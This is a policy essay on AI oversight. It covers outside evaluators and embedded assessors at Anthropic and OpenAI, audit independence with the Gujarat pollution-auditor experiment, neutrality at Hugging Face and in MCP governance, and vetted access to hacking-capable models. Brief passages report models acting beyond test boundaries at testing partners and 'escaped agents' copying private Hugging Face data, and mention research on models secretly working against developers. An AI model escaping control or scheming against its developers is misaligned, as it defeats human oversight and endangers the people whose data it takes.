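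### When many developers use the same tester

Irregular is a security company that tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI listed it under its old name, Pattern Labs, along with METR and Apollo, as one of the independent laboratories that had checked OpenAI's models for serious risks. Irregular also works for OpenAI's competitors, and incidents occurred in its tests for both Meta and Google in 2026.

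A cyber evaluation can do harm if the tester sets it up badly. Testers often ask for a version of the model with weaker safeguards, because refusals would hide some of what it can do. If that version gets out of the test, it may be more dangerous than the one the public can use. OpenAI (2026) disclosed incidents in August at two outside testing partners, where the set-up of the tests and the models' growing abilities together let models act beyond the intended boundaries.

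When developers share a tester, errors become rarer but affect more developers at once. Suppose five developers each use a different tester, and each tester has a 2% chance of a serious configuration error in a year. The chance that at least one developer is affected is about 9.6%, but it is almost impossible for all five to be affected at once. If all five share one tester and one set-up, the chance of an error falls to 2%, but any error affects all of them. The average number of affected developers is the same in both cases, but with a shared tester the industry loses a second tester whose different methods might have revealed the error.

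Sharing a tester still has advantages. A tester with several clients sees more models, and can correct a fault for all of them after finding it once. Using separate testers could duplicate work at the developers' expense, and experienced testers are scarce. METR is in a similar position to Irregular, since Anthropic and OpenAI both rely on it and it has investigated incidents at both. That makes it close to a critical capability, even though it owns neither the models nor the computers it needs.

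### METR's staff inside Anthropic

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access to Anthropic, similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how models are trained as well as the finished models. People in the field call them embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

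By 15 October six METR employees had company computers, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing the redacted material.

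These terms are much better than those METR had accepted from OpenAI four months earlier. When METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it said that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post.

From August to October, METR's staff studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In their report, a German version of which appears in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, they say that METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence on the grounds that the details could help other developers. METR described what kinds of evidence were missing and warned that readers had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. Trade secrets are a legitimate concern, especially if publishing them would speed up the competition that worries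 METR. But when readers have to trust METR's judgement more, it also matters more who pays METR.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at will. The essay also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that METR shares a research centre with some of those employees. Weaker ties than these might require an accountant to give up an audit.

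Gyges is right about the comparison with banking, because Anthropic could tell METR to leave and a bank can't do that to its supervisors. METR would presumably say publicly that it had been told to leave, which would embarrass Anthropic after it had promoted the arrangement. This gives METR some protection for as long as journalists and customers care, but less than a legal right to stay would.

Anthropic is developing three levels of access for evaluators, and only METR has the highest. Evaluators at the second level can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to redactions. Those at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, at the lowest level, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report.

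Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate its models, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet. Accenture may do careful work, but it has the most to lose from a quarrel with Anthropic. The same article reports that Anthropic has also discussed pilots in which nonprofits would use their own funds.

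### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman promised in September to match Amodei's pledge. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo, Goodfire and Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI systems behave. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but concluded that their access was nothing like an employee's.

Each assessor has a limited task. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI acknowledged that this was narrower than the survey METR had proposed. Goodfire will monitor training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and cannot tell the public what it learns about models that OpenAI uses only internally. None of the four has the job of checking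 whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, which was the first task on Amodei's list.

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Six of its staff will spend four months studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. They may speak only to employees OpenAI selects, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI can withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

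Apollo also cannot publish what an OpenAI employee tells it, for example that managers ignored a warning, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits the report. The rule protects OpenAI from office gossip, but it is a serious obstacle to reporting undocumented facts.

The assessors also lack access to Slack, where employees discuss their work. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees at all, and that such conversations "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program;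 researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)).

Employees may hesitate to talk even when the rules allow it. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed Balesni's account of a climate of fear, according to a CNBC report carried by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but an employee who has seen three colleagues dismissed might well say less to Apollo.

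OpenAI chose all four organisations and defined what each would study. The first engagements are short, so OpenAI can stop working with a troublesome organisation by not arranging a second one. METR's rules prevent it from taking OpenAI's money. Apollo and Goodfire have no such rule, so the payment terms of their contracts would be worth publishing.

### External auditors under the White House Accord and state law

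The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 encourages its signatories to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". Six companies signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. OpenAI presents its four assessments as part of its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

The accord is voluntary, so each company picks its own auditor, agrees the price and can replace the auditor later, all without needing official approval. Companies also pay their own financial auditors, which creates a similar conflict of interest, but listed companies must be audited and their auditors answer to a regulator.

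Two California bills would give the state a role. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models, and withdraw approval from any that did the work badly. Nobody has that power over embedded evaluators today. Certification would be optional but would help a developer defend itself in court if its model injured someone. The developer would choose an approved organisation and presumably pay it. However, the legal benefit would give developers a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier, and certifiers a reason to be lenient.

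The 2025 version of AB 1405, a bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would require AI auditors to register with a state agency and let members of the public report misconduct by an auditor. A register helps companies and courts recognise bad auditors, but each company would still choose, pay and dismiss its own.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. A legal duty to be audited removes the easiest way to avoid scrutiny, which is never to arrange an audit, but it does not by itself make the auditor independent. A developer that hires its own auditor under such a law could replace a strict auditor with a lenient one the next year, unless the state had to approve the change or the auditor had a fixed term.

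### The Gujarat experiment

Polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the private auditors who measured their emissions. The auditors reported to the state's pollution regulator but depended on the factories for their next job. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative with the regulator's help and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

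The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly selected about half of them for new rules, and the rest continued as before. Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random instead of letting it choose one, and the auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technicians repeated the measurements at some plants, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate readings.

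Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The difference remained when the researchers compared reports by the same auditors under both systems, so the new rules had not simply attracted more honest people.

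The plants also cut their pollution by an average of about 0.21 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the typical variation between plants. The plants that polluted most made the largest cuts.

The experiment gives strong evidence that auditors slant their findings in companies' favour when the companies they inspect choose and pay them. It can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked at the same time. An AI developer that copied only the central pool might not get the same improvement.

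Random assignment would be difficult with so few evaluators. Gujarat had many auditors who could all measure smoke from a chimney, but SecureBio knows about biological weapons and Irregular about cyberattacks, so neither could take over the other's work. A regulator could still draw lots within each speciality once it had at least two competent organisations. The regulator would also have to guard trade secrets, because an evaluator might examine one developer and then its main competitor.

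Repeat checks look easier to adopt. A second evaluator could repeat a sample of the tests with the same access and see whether it got the same results. But two honest evaluators may disagree about a model more often than two technicians measuring pollution from the same chimney. METR warned that its June measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on its choices of method. Paying evaluators more when they agree, as in Gujarat, might encourage them to copy each other.

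A central pool would need a reliable source of money. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluation needs "a viable business model". A levy on developers could provide one. At 0.1% of revenue, a company with $50 billion in annual sales would pay $50 million. The money would still come from developers, but none could reward or punish a particular evaluator. Philanthropy already separates evaluators from developers in a similar way, but philanthropists can stop giving, while a levy would continue until legislators repealed it. Whoever ran the pool would gain considerable power over evaluators, so the public would need to know how they made decisions and who could replace them.

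Gujarat also had a regulator that could punish a plant after reading the auditor's report, so plants had a reason to reduce their emissions once the reports became accurate. METR can tell the public that a model is dangerous, but cannot order Anthropic or OpenAI to stop using it.

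## Hugging Face and the Agentic AI Foundation: platforms and standards that promise neutrality

Besides sharing a few testers, many competing AI companies publish models on the same website, Hugging Face, and connect their models to other software through the same standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, has agreed to buy Hugging Face. The Agentic AI Foundation, which technology companies fund and run together, hosts MCP. Users of both Hugging Face and MCP have been promised that no competitor will get special treatment.

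A promise of neutrality can mean that the same rules apply to everyone (formal neutrality) or that no participant can steer the result (practical neutrality). Suppose a website lets people run a model on any manufacturer's chips but selects Nvidia's by default. The same rules apply to every manufacturer, but most people will probably keep the default, so Nvidia will gain customers.

### What others depend on Hugging Face for

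More than 18 million people use Hugging Face to share over 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and a million applications, according to NVIDIA. Developers that publish their models' weights usually put them there. Hugging Face also maintains Transformers, a free software library that lets programs download models from the site by name. If the site closed, many of these programs would fail unless their users had kept copies of the models. Companies also store unreleased work in private areas of the site, and OpenAI's escaped agents copied some of it in July 2026.

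Nvidia's competitors also use Hugging Face to test and optimise models for their chips, and may be less willing to rely on it under Nvidia's ownership, as The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) points out. A chip that runs a popular new model badly is hard to sell, so a company such as AMD wants its engineers working with Hugging Face's before the model comes out. After the sale, that would mean sharing its plans with a subsidiary of its main rival.

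Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, used to keep Nvidia at a distance. In 2025 he turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia that would have valued the company at $7 billion, and he has called concentration of power the biggest risk in AI, according to Lilly (2026), in *It's Official*. In September 2026 he accepted a price of $12.93 billion. Hale (2026) reported in *'The planets aligned'* that about $1 billion of that is for retaining staff.

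Stanciuc (2026) calculated in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* that the total is about 86 times Hugging Face's annualised revenue of $150 million. Hosting fees alone would take a very long time to repay it. Nvidia may expect fast growth, since Hugging Face hopes to reach 100 million users. But selling an extra $150 million of chips would bring in as much revenue as Hugging Face does in a year, so Nvidia has a strong reason to care how the site affects chip sales.

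### What Nvidia promised and who could enforce it

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that Hugging Face would stay open to the whole industry. It would accept open models from every developer and support competing clouds and chips, and nobody would need Nvidia hardware to build on the site or deploy models through it.

These are mostly promises of formal neutrality. Huang did not say how the site would rank models in search results, or whether Nvidia's sales staff could see what users do there. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) notes that ownership would show Nvidia which models are becoming popular and which datasets its customers download. A chip designer could use that information to decide what its next product should do well, months before competitors noticed the trend. Nvidia also publishes more than 500 of its own models on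 Hugging Face, so it would be competing for attention on a site it runs.

Nvidia has good commercial reasons to keep the site open. Free models create demand for chips to run them on, and developers would leave a site that became mainly a way to sell one manufacturer's chips. These incentives protect users fairly well against a ban on AMD's chips, which everyone would notice, but less well against small advantages, such as Nvidia's chips getting each new feature a month early.

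Huang made the promises in a blog post, with no end date and no outside body to enforce them. A user whose model slipped down the rankings would struggle to show that Nvidia had broken a contract. US consumer protection officials can act against deceptive statements, but a company that sincerely makes a promise in 2026 and abandons it in 2030 has not obviously deceived anyone. Microsoft said in 2018 that GitHub, the code-sharing site it was buying, would operate independently. In 2025 it absorbed GitHub into its AI division and did not replace GitHub's departing chief executive. GitHub remained open to Microsoft's competitors even after it lost that independence.

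Nvidia could make its promises harder to abandon by writing them into contracts with chip designers, or by giving an independent foundation a special voting share with a veto over changes to the site's access rules. A competition authority could also demand binding commitments before approving the purchase.

### Merger review in the US and Europe

The US Department of Justice has asked whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia capture a "fundamental distribution point" for AI, according to a late October 2026 Reuters report, carried by NDTV as *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. The department routinely questions companies about proposed mergers, so its inquiries do not mean it will oppose this one.

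To stop the deal, the department would have to persuade a court that the deal may substantially lessen competition. This is easier to prove when a company buys a direct competitor. Nvidia and Hugging Face mostly do different things, so the government would need to show that Nvidia could use the site to weaken other chip designers and would gain by doing so. The case could also be settled with a court order that required equal technical support for competing chips, overseen by an independent monitor, which would make part of Huang's blog post legally binding.

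The department is also examining Nvidia's purchase of SchedMD in December 2025. SchedMD maintains open-source software that many supercomputers use to schedule their work, including machines with other companies' chips. Nvidia promised continued open access then too. If officials find that users of those other chips have received slower help since the sale, that will be better evidence about Hugging Face than any forecast.

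Hugging Face may be too small for its sale to trigger automatic EU merger review. The lower of the EU's two main revenue tests requires at least two companies in the deal to each earn more than €100 million within the EU, which would be most of Hugging Face's worldwide revenue. A national authority can still refer a smaller deal to the European Commission. Italy did this in 2024 when Nvidia bought the software company Run:ai for a reported $700 million, and the Commission accepted the case because of a possible threat to competition, according to *Nvidia's $700 million Run:ai acquisition faces EU antitrust scrutiny* (Profit by Pakistan Today, 2024). The Commission approved the purchase without conditions that December.

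Nvidia gave up its purchase of the chip designer Arm in 2022 after the US Federal Trade Commission sued to block it. Authorities in the US, the EU, Britain, France, South Korea and China have since opened inquiries into Nvidia, but *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* (Kirkwood, 2025) found that these efforts had largely stalled. Officials have more leverage over a pending merger than in a general inquiry because the buyer wants to close the deal. They can sue after it closes, but separating two companies that have combined their staff and systems is much harder.

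### Who pays for the Agentic AI Foundation

MCP is a common format that AI applications use to request data from other software or trigger actions in it, such as searching a company's files or booking a meeting. Connecting 10 AI applications to 50 tools could take 500 separate connectors without a standard, but 60 implementations with one, because each application and each tool needs to support the standard only once.

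Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and its competitors adopted it. By July 2026 programmers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). (One programmer's automated systems can account for thousands of downloads, so the number of users is far smaller.)

In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which it had founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. Despite its name, the foundation has no endowment like the Novo Nordisk Foundation's. It is a "directed fund" of the Linux Foundation, a trade association that looks after shared software, and members' fees pay for its work. The price of membership determines a company's place on the governing board:

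| Membership | Fee for existing Linux Foundation members | Seats on the governing board |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum, limited to eight | $350,000 | One each |
| Gold | $200,000 | A shared seat, filled by election |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on size | None listed |
| Associate, for approved nonprofits, universities and public bodies | Free | None |

The Agentic AI Foundation lists these prices and marks Platinum membership as unavailable. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took the eight places at launch, so a ninth company cannot buy a guaranteed seat. At the listed rates, the 18 Gold members that joined in February 2026 would together pay at least $3.6 million, compared with $2.8 million for the eight Platinum members. Yet the Gold members share one seat, which Shopify's Zhong Wu holds.

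AWS chairs the Agentic AI Foundation's board and Google's representative is its treasurer, according to the foundation's *Governing Board* page. The board decides how to spend the money and which new projects to accept. A technical committee, with one representative from each Platinum member, sets the requirements for new projects and reviews proposals. *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, by the board's chair (Nalley, 2026), explains that the committee's meetings are recorded and open to observers. Outsiders can therefore learn a good deal about how the committee works, but a start-up that wanted the foundation to adopt an alternative to MCP would be asking eight large companies, most of which have already built MCP into their products.

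### Who decides what goes into MCP

Engineers called maintainers, not the board, control MCP's technical direction, so paying $350,000 does not buy a vote on the standard itself. When Anthropic gave MCP away, the project's announcement, Model Context Protocol (2025), said that "for MCP little changes" because the same maintainers would stay in charge.

Under the Model Context Protocol project's rules, no company has a reserved place among the maintainers. People take part as individuals and keep their roles if they change jobs. Core Maintainers vote on changes to the standard. Two Lead Maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the Core Maintainers. The Lead Maintainers hold their positions for life, and if one leaves, the other chooses the successor.

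Both Lead Maintainers work for Anthropic. So do two of the six other Core Maintainers, Peter Alexander and Paul Carleton, according to the employers the project and the foundation listed in early 2026. The other four come from AWS, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The arrangement is therefore almost completely neutral in formal terms, but Anthropic's employees can make the final decision on the standard and on who else gets to vote.

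Only the Lead Maintainers can propose changes to these rules. Two-thirds of the Core Maintainers must then agree, along with LF Projects, the Linux Foundation company that formally houses MCP. If the Lead Maintainers vote as part of the Core group, a change needs six votes out of eight. Four of the eight voters work for Anthropic, so a change would need the support of at least two Anthropic employees and two other maintainers.

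Software projects often give one or two people the final say, because trying to please everyone can leave a standard with many incompatible options. Python's inventor had this role for decades, to most users' satisfaction. MCP's Lead Maintainers are supposed to explain their decisions publicly and to step in only when others are deadlocked or a governance question is contested. Soria Parra helped create MCP, so he may owe his position more to his expertise than to his employer. Still, both Lead Maintainers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and they can veto a change that would help ChatGPT more than Claude.

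Nalley cites MCP Apps, an extension that lets tools display charts and forms inside a conversation, as evidence that the foundation works. OpenAI and Anthropic developed it together, partly from OpenAI's design, and he attributes their cooperation to MCP's move to neutral governance. The extension does show that the maintainers will accept a competitor's ideas. But the two companies published the proposal in November 2025, before the foundation existed. They already had enough reason to cooperate, since neither wanted toolmakers to build everything twice.

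### Who owns MCP's name

TrademarkDir's *MODEL CONTEXT PROTOCOL* entry still listed Anthropic as the trademark's owner in US register data from February 2026, two months after the donation. In April, Anthropic was still the applicant for the name and logo in Canada, according to *MODEL CONTEXT PROTOCOL & Logo* (2025), CIPO's entry in the Canadian trademark register. Transfers can take months to appear in a register, so Anthropic may have handed over the name since then, or agreed to do so.

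The owner of the MCP trademark has some influence over what counts as genuine MCP, because it can object when someone uses the name misleadingly, for example to sell software that does not follow the standard. MCP's Apache 2.0 licence lets people copy and change the code but does not give them rights to the name. But Anthropic's American trademark rights are fairly weak. The trademark office put the name on its supplemental register, which is for names that mostly describe a product, and registration there does not create a legal presumption that the owner's claim is valid.

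### Redis, Valkey and the right to leave

Defenders of open-source software often say that control over it hardly matters, because dissatisfied users can "fork" it, meaning copy the code and continue without the owner. The clearest recent success began on 20 March 2024, when Redis announced stricter licence terms for new versions of its widely used database. Cloud companies could no longer sell those versions as a service without an agreement with Redis. Eight days later the Linux Foundation announced Valkey, a fork of the last version under the old licence, with support from AWS, Google Cloud, Oracle, Ericsson and Snap.

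Redis could not withdraw the old licence from code it had already released. Several experienced outside contributors moved to Valkey, and the cloud companies had engineers to maintain it and customers to use it. Because Valkey began as a copy of Redis, most customers could switch without rewriting their programs. The threat of leaving, at least from companies the size of AWS, led Redis to offer an open-source licence again in May 2025, although not the permissive one it had dropped.

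Copying MCP's code would be even easier, since the standard is mostly a document and some software kits, but persuading people to use the copy would be harder. A company can change its database without asking anyone, whereas a new protocol is useful only if both applications and tools support it. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft could probably get one adopted together because they own some of the most popular applications. A small toolmaker that disliked a change to MCP would have to use whichever protocol the large companies supported. The right to leave is therefore most valuable to companies that already have seats on the foundation's board.

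Anyone can copy Hugging Face's Transformers library, and most of the public models on its platform are free to download. If the average model took up 10 gigabytes, 3 million models would take up 30 million gigabytes, which would cost $600,000 a month to store at a monthly rate of two cents per gigabyte. Large companies could easily pay that, though serving the downloads would cost more.

But copying the files would not reproduce the service. The new site would lack private models unless their owners moved them, and some public models have licences that forbid redistribution. Millions of links and programs would still point to Hugging Face. A developer who moved alone would lose most of the model's potential users, so each developer would have a reason to wait for the others to move first. Valkey's backers avoided this problem because five large companies could agree to move together, which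 would be much harder for Hugging Face's 18 million users.

China provides the best evidence that a substitute for Hugging Face is possible. Hugging Face has been hard to reach from the mainland since 2023, and many developers there use ModelScope, a similar site run by the technology company Alibaba. Alibaba had the money to fund it, and the blocking of Hugging Face left Chinese developers with little reason to wait for others to switch first. Nvidia's competitors have enough money to fund such a site elsewhere, but no similar event has pushed developers there to move all at once. Small advantages for Nvidia's chips on Hugging Face would be unlikely to do so.

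### Facebook and the Libra Association

If leaving is impractical, users may hope that officials will look beyond a body's neutral rules. In June 2019 Facebook announced Libra, a planned digital currency that the Libra Association in Geneva would control. The association had 28 founding members, including Visa, Mastercard and Uber. Facebook took part through a subsidiary, and on paper it had no more power than any other member, because the rules capped each founding member at one vote or 1% of the total, whichever was larger.

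Officials paid little attention to the voting rules. Facebook's engineers had designed the system, and Facebook's apps would bring the currency to more than 2 billion people. In July senior Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee asked Facebook's executives, not the association's other members, to stop work on Libra. France's finance minister said he could not allow it to develop in Europe. In October two senators warned Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Stripe that joining could bring closer scrutiny of all their payment activities. All three withdrew within days. Later that month Mark Zuckerberg told Congress that Facebook would leave the association if it launched Libra without American regulators' approval.

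The association simplified the currency, renamed itself Diem and moved its main operations to the US, but sold its assets in 2022. No court had ruled against it, but its chief executive, Stuart Levey, said talks with federal regulators had made it clear the project could not go ahead.

Officials could treat Libra as Facebook's project largely because a payment system needs regulators' permission, and its members had banking and payment businesses to protect. Nvidia also needs clearance, but only once, for the purchase. Anthropic's employees could approve a new version of MCP without any government's permission. An official who suspected them of favouring Claude would have to find evidence that a company had broken competition law.

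## Mythos and Astra: companies that choose who may use a dangerous capability

Anthropic and OpenAI openly choose who may use their models that are unusually good at hacking, whereas Nvidia and the engineers behind MCP promise to treat every user alike. Anthropic lets only organisations and people it has vetted use its Claude Mythos models, and OpenAI restricts the strongest cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra in a similar way. Both companies say this gives defenders time to repair their systems before attackers have equally good tools, but it also leaves two private companies to decide who gets that time.

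### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Mythos is a general-purpose model, but its ability to find software flaws is as useful to criminals as to the people who fix those flaws. Anthropic had privately warned senior US officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks significantly more likely that year, according to an Axios report cited by Fortune (2026).

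Anthropic's trust reportedly advised on the release, but the company chose the users. It shared the model through Project Glasswing, whose eleven named launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations received access. In June Anthropic added about 150 more from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care.

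In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic explained its choice of partners by saying that a successful attack on any partner's software could be catastrophic, and that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to set priorities, but the estimates are Anthropic's own, and an organisation could not use them to work out whether it qualified. A hospital serving 500,000 people would rank low on this measure, even though an attack on it could kill patients.

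All eleven named partners are American. Amazon and Google also own shares in Anthropic and supply its computing power. Much of the world runs on the partners' software, so this does not prove favouritism. But a CrowdStrike competitor that had to wait for access would have had both commercial and public-interest reasons to object.

### Who can apply, and what happens to those refused

Anthropic has since moved from choosing partners towards taking applications. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which it extended to Mythos in October 2026, has three tiers:

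| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Protecting systems and investigating attacks | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised tests that imitate attackers | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

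Most of the criteria for the first two tiers are concrete. An individual must show a government identity document. A testing firm can qualify for the Red Team tier with a recognised accreditation. A small firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, public information about its services and evidence of recent work. Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee approval. For the Specialized tier, Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government, so a foreign electricity company that wanted this access would have to satisfy both.

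Rejected applicants can keep using Anthropic's ordinary models and can apply again after seven days. Anthropic's published rules include no appeal process. The company can narrow or withdraw access it has granted, at its "sole discretion", if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has a lower tier called Blue for verified defensive work and an upper tier called Red for authorised offensive testing. OpenAI slowed Astra's development in August 2026 because it could not rule out that the model had dangerous hacking abilities, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. Ordinary customers and most Blue users now get Astra with standard safeguards. Red users get a version that refuses fewer requests, while GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised security model, needs separate approval, according to OpenAI.

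Applicants to Daybreak must be working on systems they own, operate or have permission to test. Companies that want to build Daybreak into their own products fill in a form. OpenAI contacts those whose work it considers a good fit, and the others may never learn why it didn't contact them.

There is no public list of the applicants either company has refused, and no outside body is known to hear appeals. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the companies treat similar applicants alike.

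### The arguments for and against restricting access

The programmer Simon Willison, who writes independently about AI, wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026) that Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos to security researchers sounded necessary to him. The early results support his view. The first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in under two months. If Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone on the first day, attackers could have looked for the same flaws at the same time.

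However, Anthropic says that the slow part is now checking, reporting and repairing the flaws the model finds, so the number of discoveries overstates how much safer the partners have become. OpenAI also argues for urgency in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), saying it wants trusted defenders to have advanced tools before attackers use AI on a large scale.

Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations will need such tools. Glasswing had about 200 partners in June, or one in a thousand even if only 200,000 organisations need the tools. The rest depended on a partner to find and repair the flaws that mattered to them. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many security workers have also met frequent refusals from frontier models. The safeguards meant to stop attackers were therefore slowing defenders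 too.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Joel Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects, on the government's behalf, to a supplier of essential military AI reserving control over its lawful uses, because commanders then cannot be sure what they will be able to do. Marciniak's idea of private governance supports a broader version of this complaint, since hospitals and banks cannot realistically negotiate their terms of access to Mythos either.

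Anthropic also has commercial interests in the rules it writes. It sells Claude Security, a product that uses Mythos to scan customers' software. Other companies need Anthropic's approval for each service they want to sell using Mythos, and cannot yet offer products that let customers prompt the model directly. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos users for 30 days to watch for misuse. This is a reasonable precaution, but the data could include details of weaknesses that a customer has not fixed.

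The case for delay is strong, at least for a few months, but the developer need not be the only judge of who gets early access. Anthropic could keep the same limits on Mythos and let an independent panel hear complaints from organisations refused access.

### How long the exclusivity lasts

Anthropic's lead over its closest competitor was short. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also appeared in April 2026 and became the second model to complete one of the simulated attacks that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses in its tests, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. But OpenAI can also restrict its models, so companies can control who has the capability until someone publishes the weights of an equally good model.

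AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured that gap in July 2026. The best open-weight model was GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June. On 70 short tasks it performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In longer simulated attacks it matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

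If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model would have matched it between 7 August and 7 November 2026. Anthropic's estimate was longer; in June it expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

The four-to-seven-month estimate is weak evidence about Mythos. It comes from comparisons with models released no later than February 2026, before the large jump in April, and AISI warned that the estimate does not predict whether open models will make the same jump. AISI's simulated networks also had no defenders fighting back, and there were fewer networks than short tasks, so AISI treated the seven-month figure as less certain. However, AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open models, so the gap may be slightly smaller than estimated.

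Later evidence points to a longer gap on the hardest work. The Decoder reported that AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, a stronger open-weight model than GLM-5.2, and found it far behind the leading US models. Those US models may have been newer than Mythos Preview, so the test doesn't show when open models will reach April's level. Four months looks like the shortest plausible period of exclusivity, and it could easily last a year.

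The price of computing is unlikely to add much time. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2.

The end of exclusivity also affects defenders and developers differently. Once an open model matches Mythos Preview, anyone who has not repaired their systems has no time left to prepare for attacks at that level. But Anthropic had reached Mythos 5.2 by November and still chooses who may use it. A developer that keeps improving its models can renew its exclusivity indefinitely, even if each model's lead lasts only a few months.

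### The June export order

The US government showed on 12 June 2026 that it could overrule Anthropic's choice of users within hours. It ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable is the public version of Mythos, with safeguards that block or limit risky work. The order covered foreign nationals inside the US and Anthropic's foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer.

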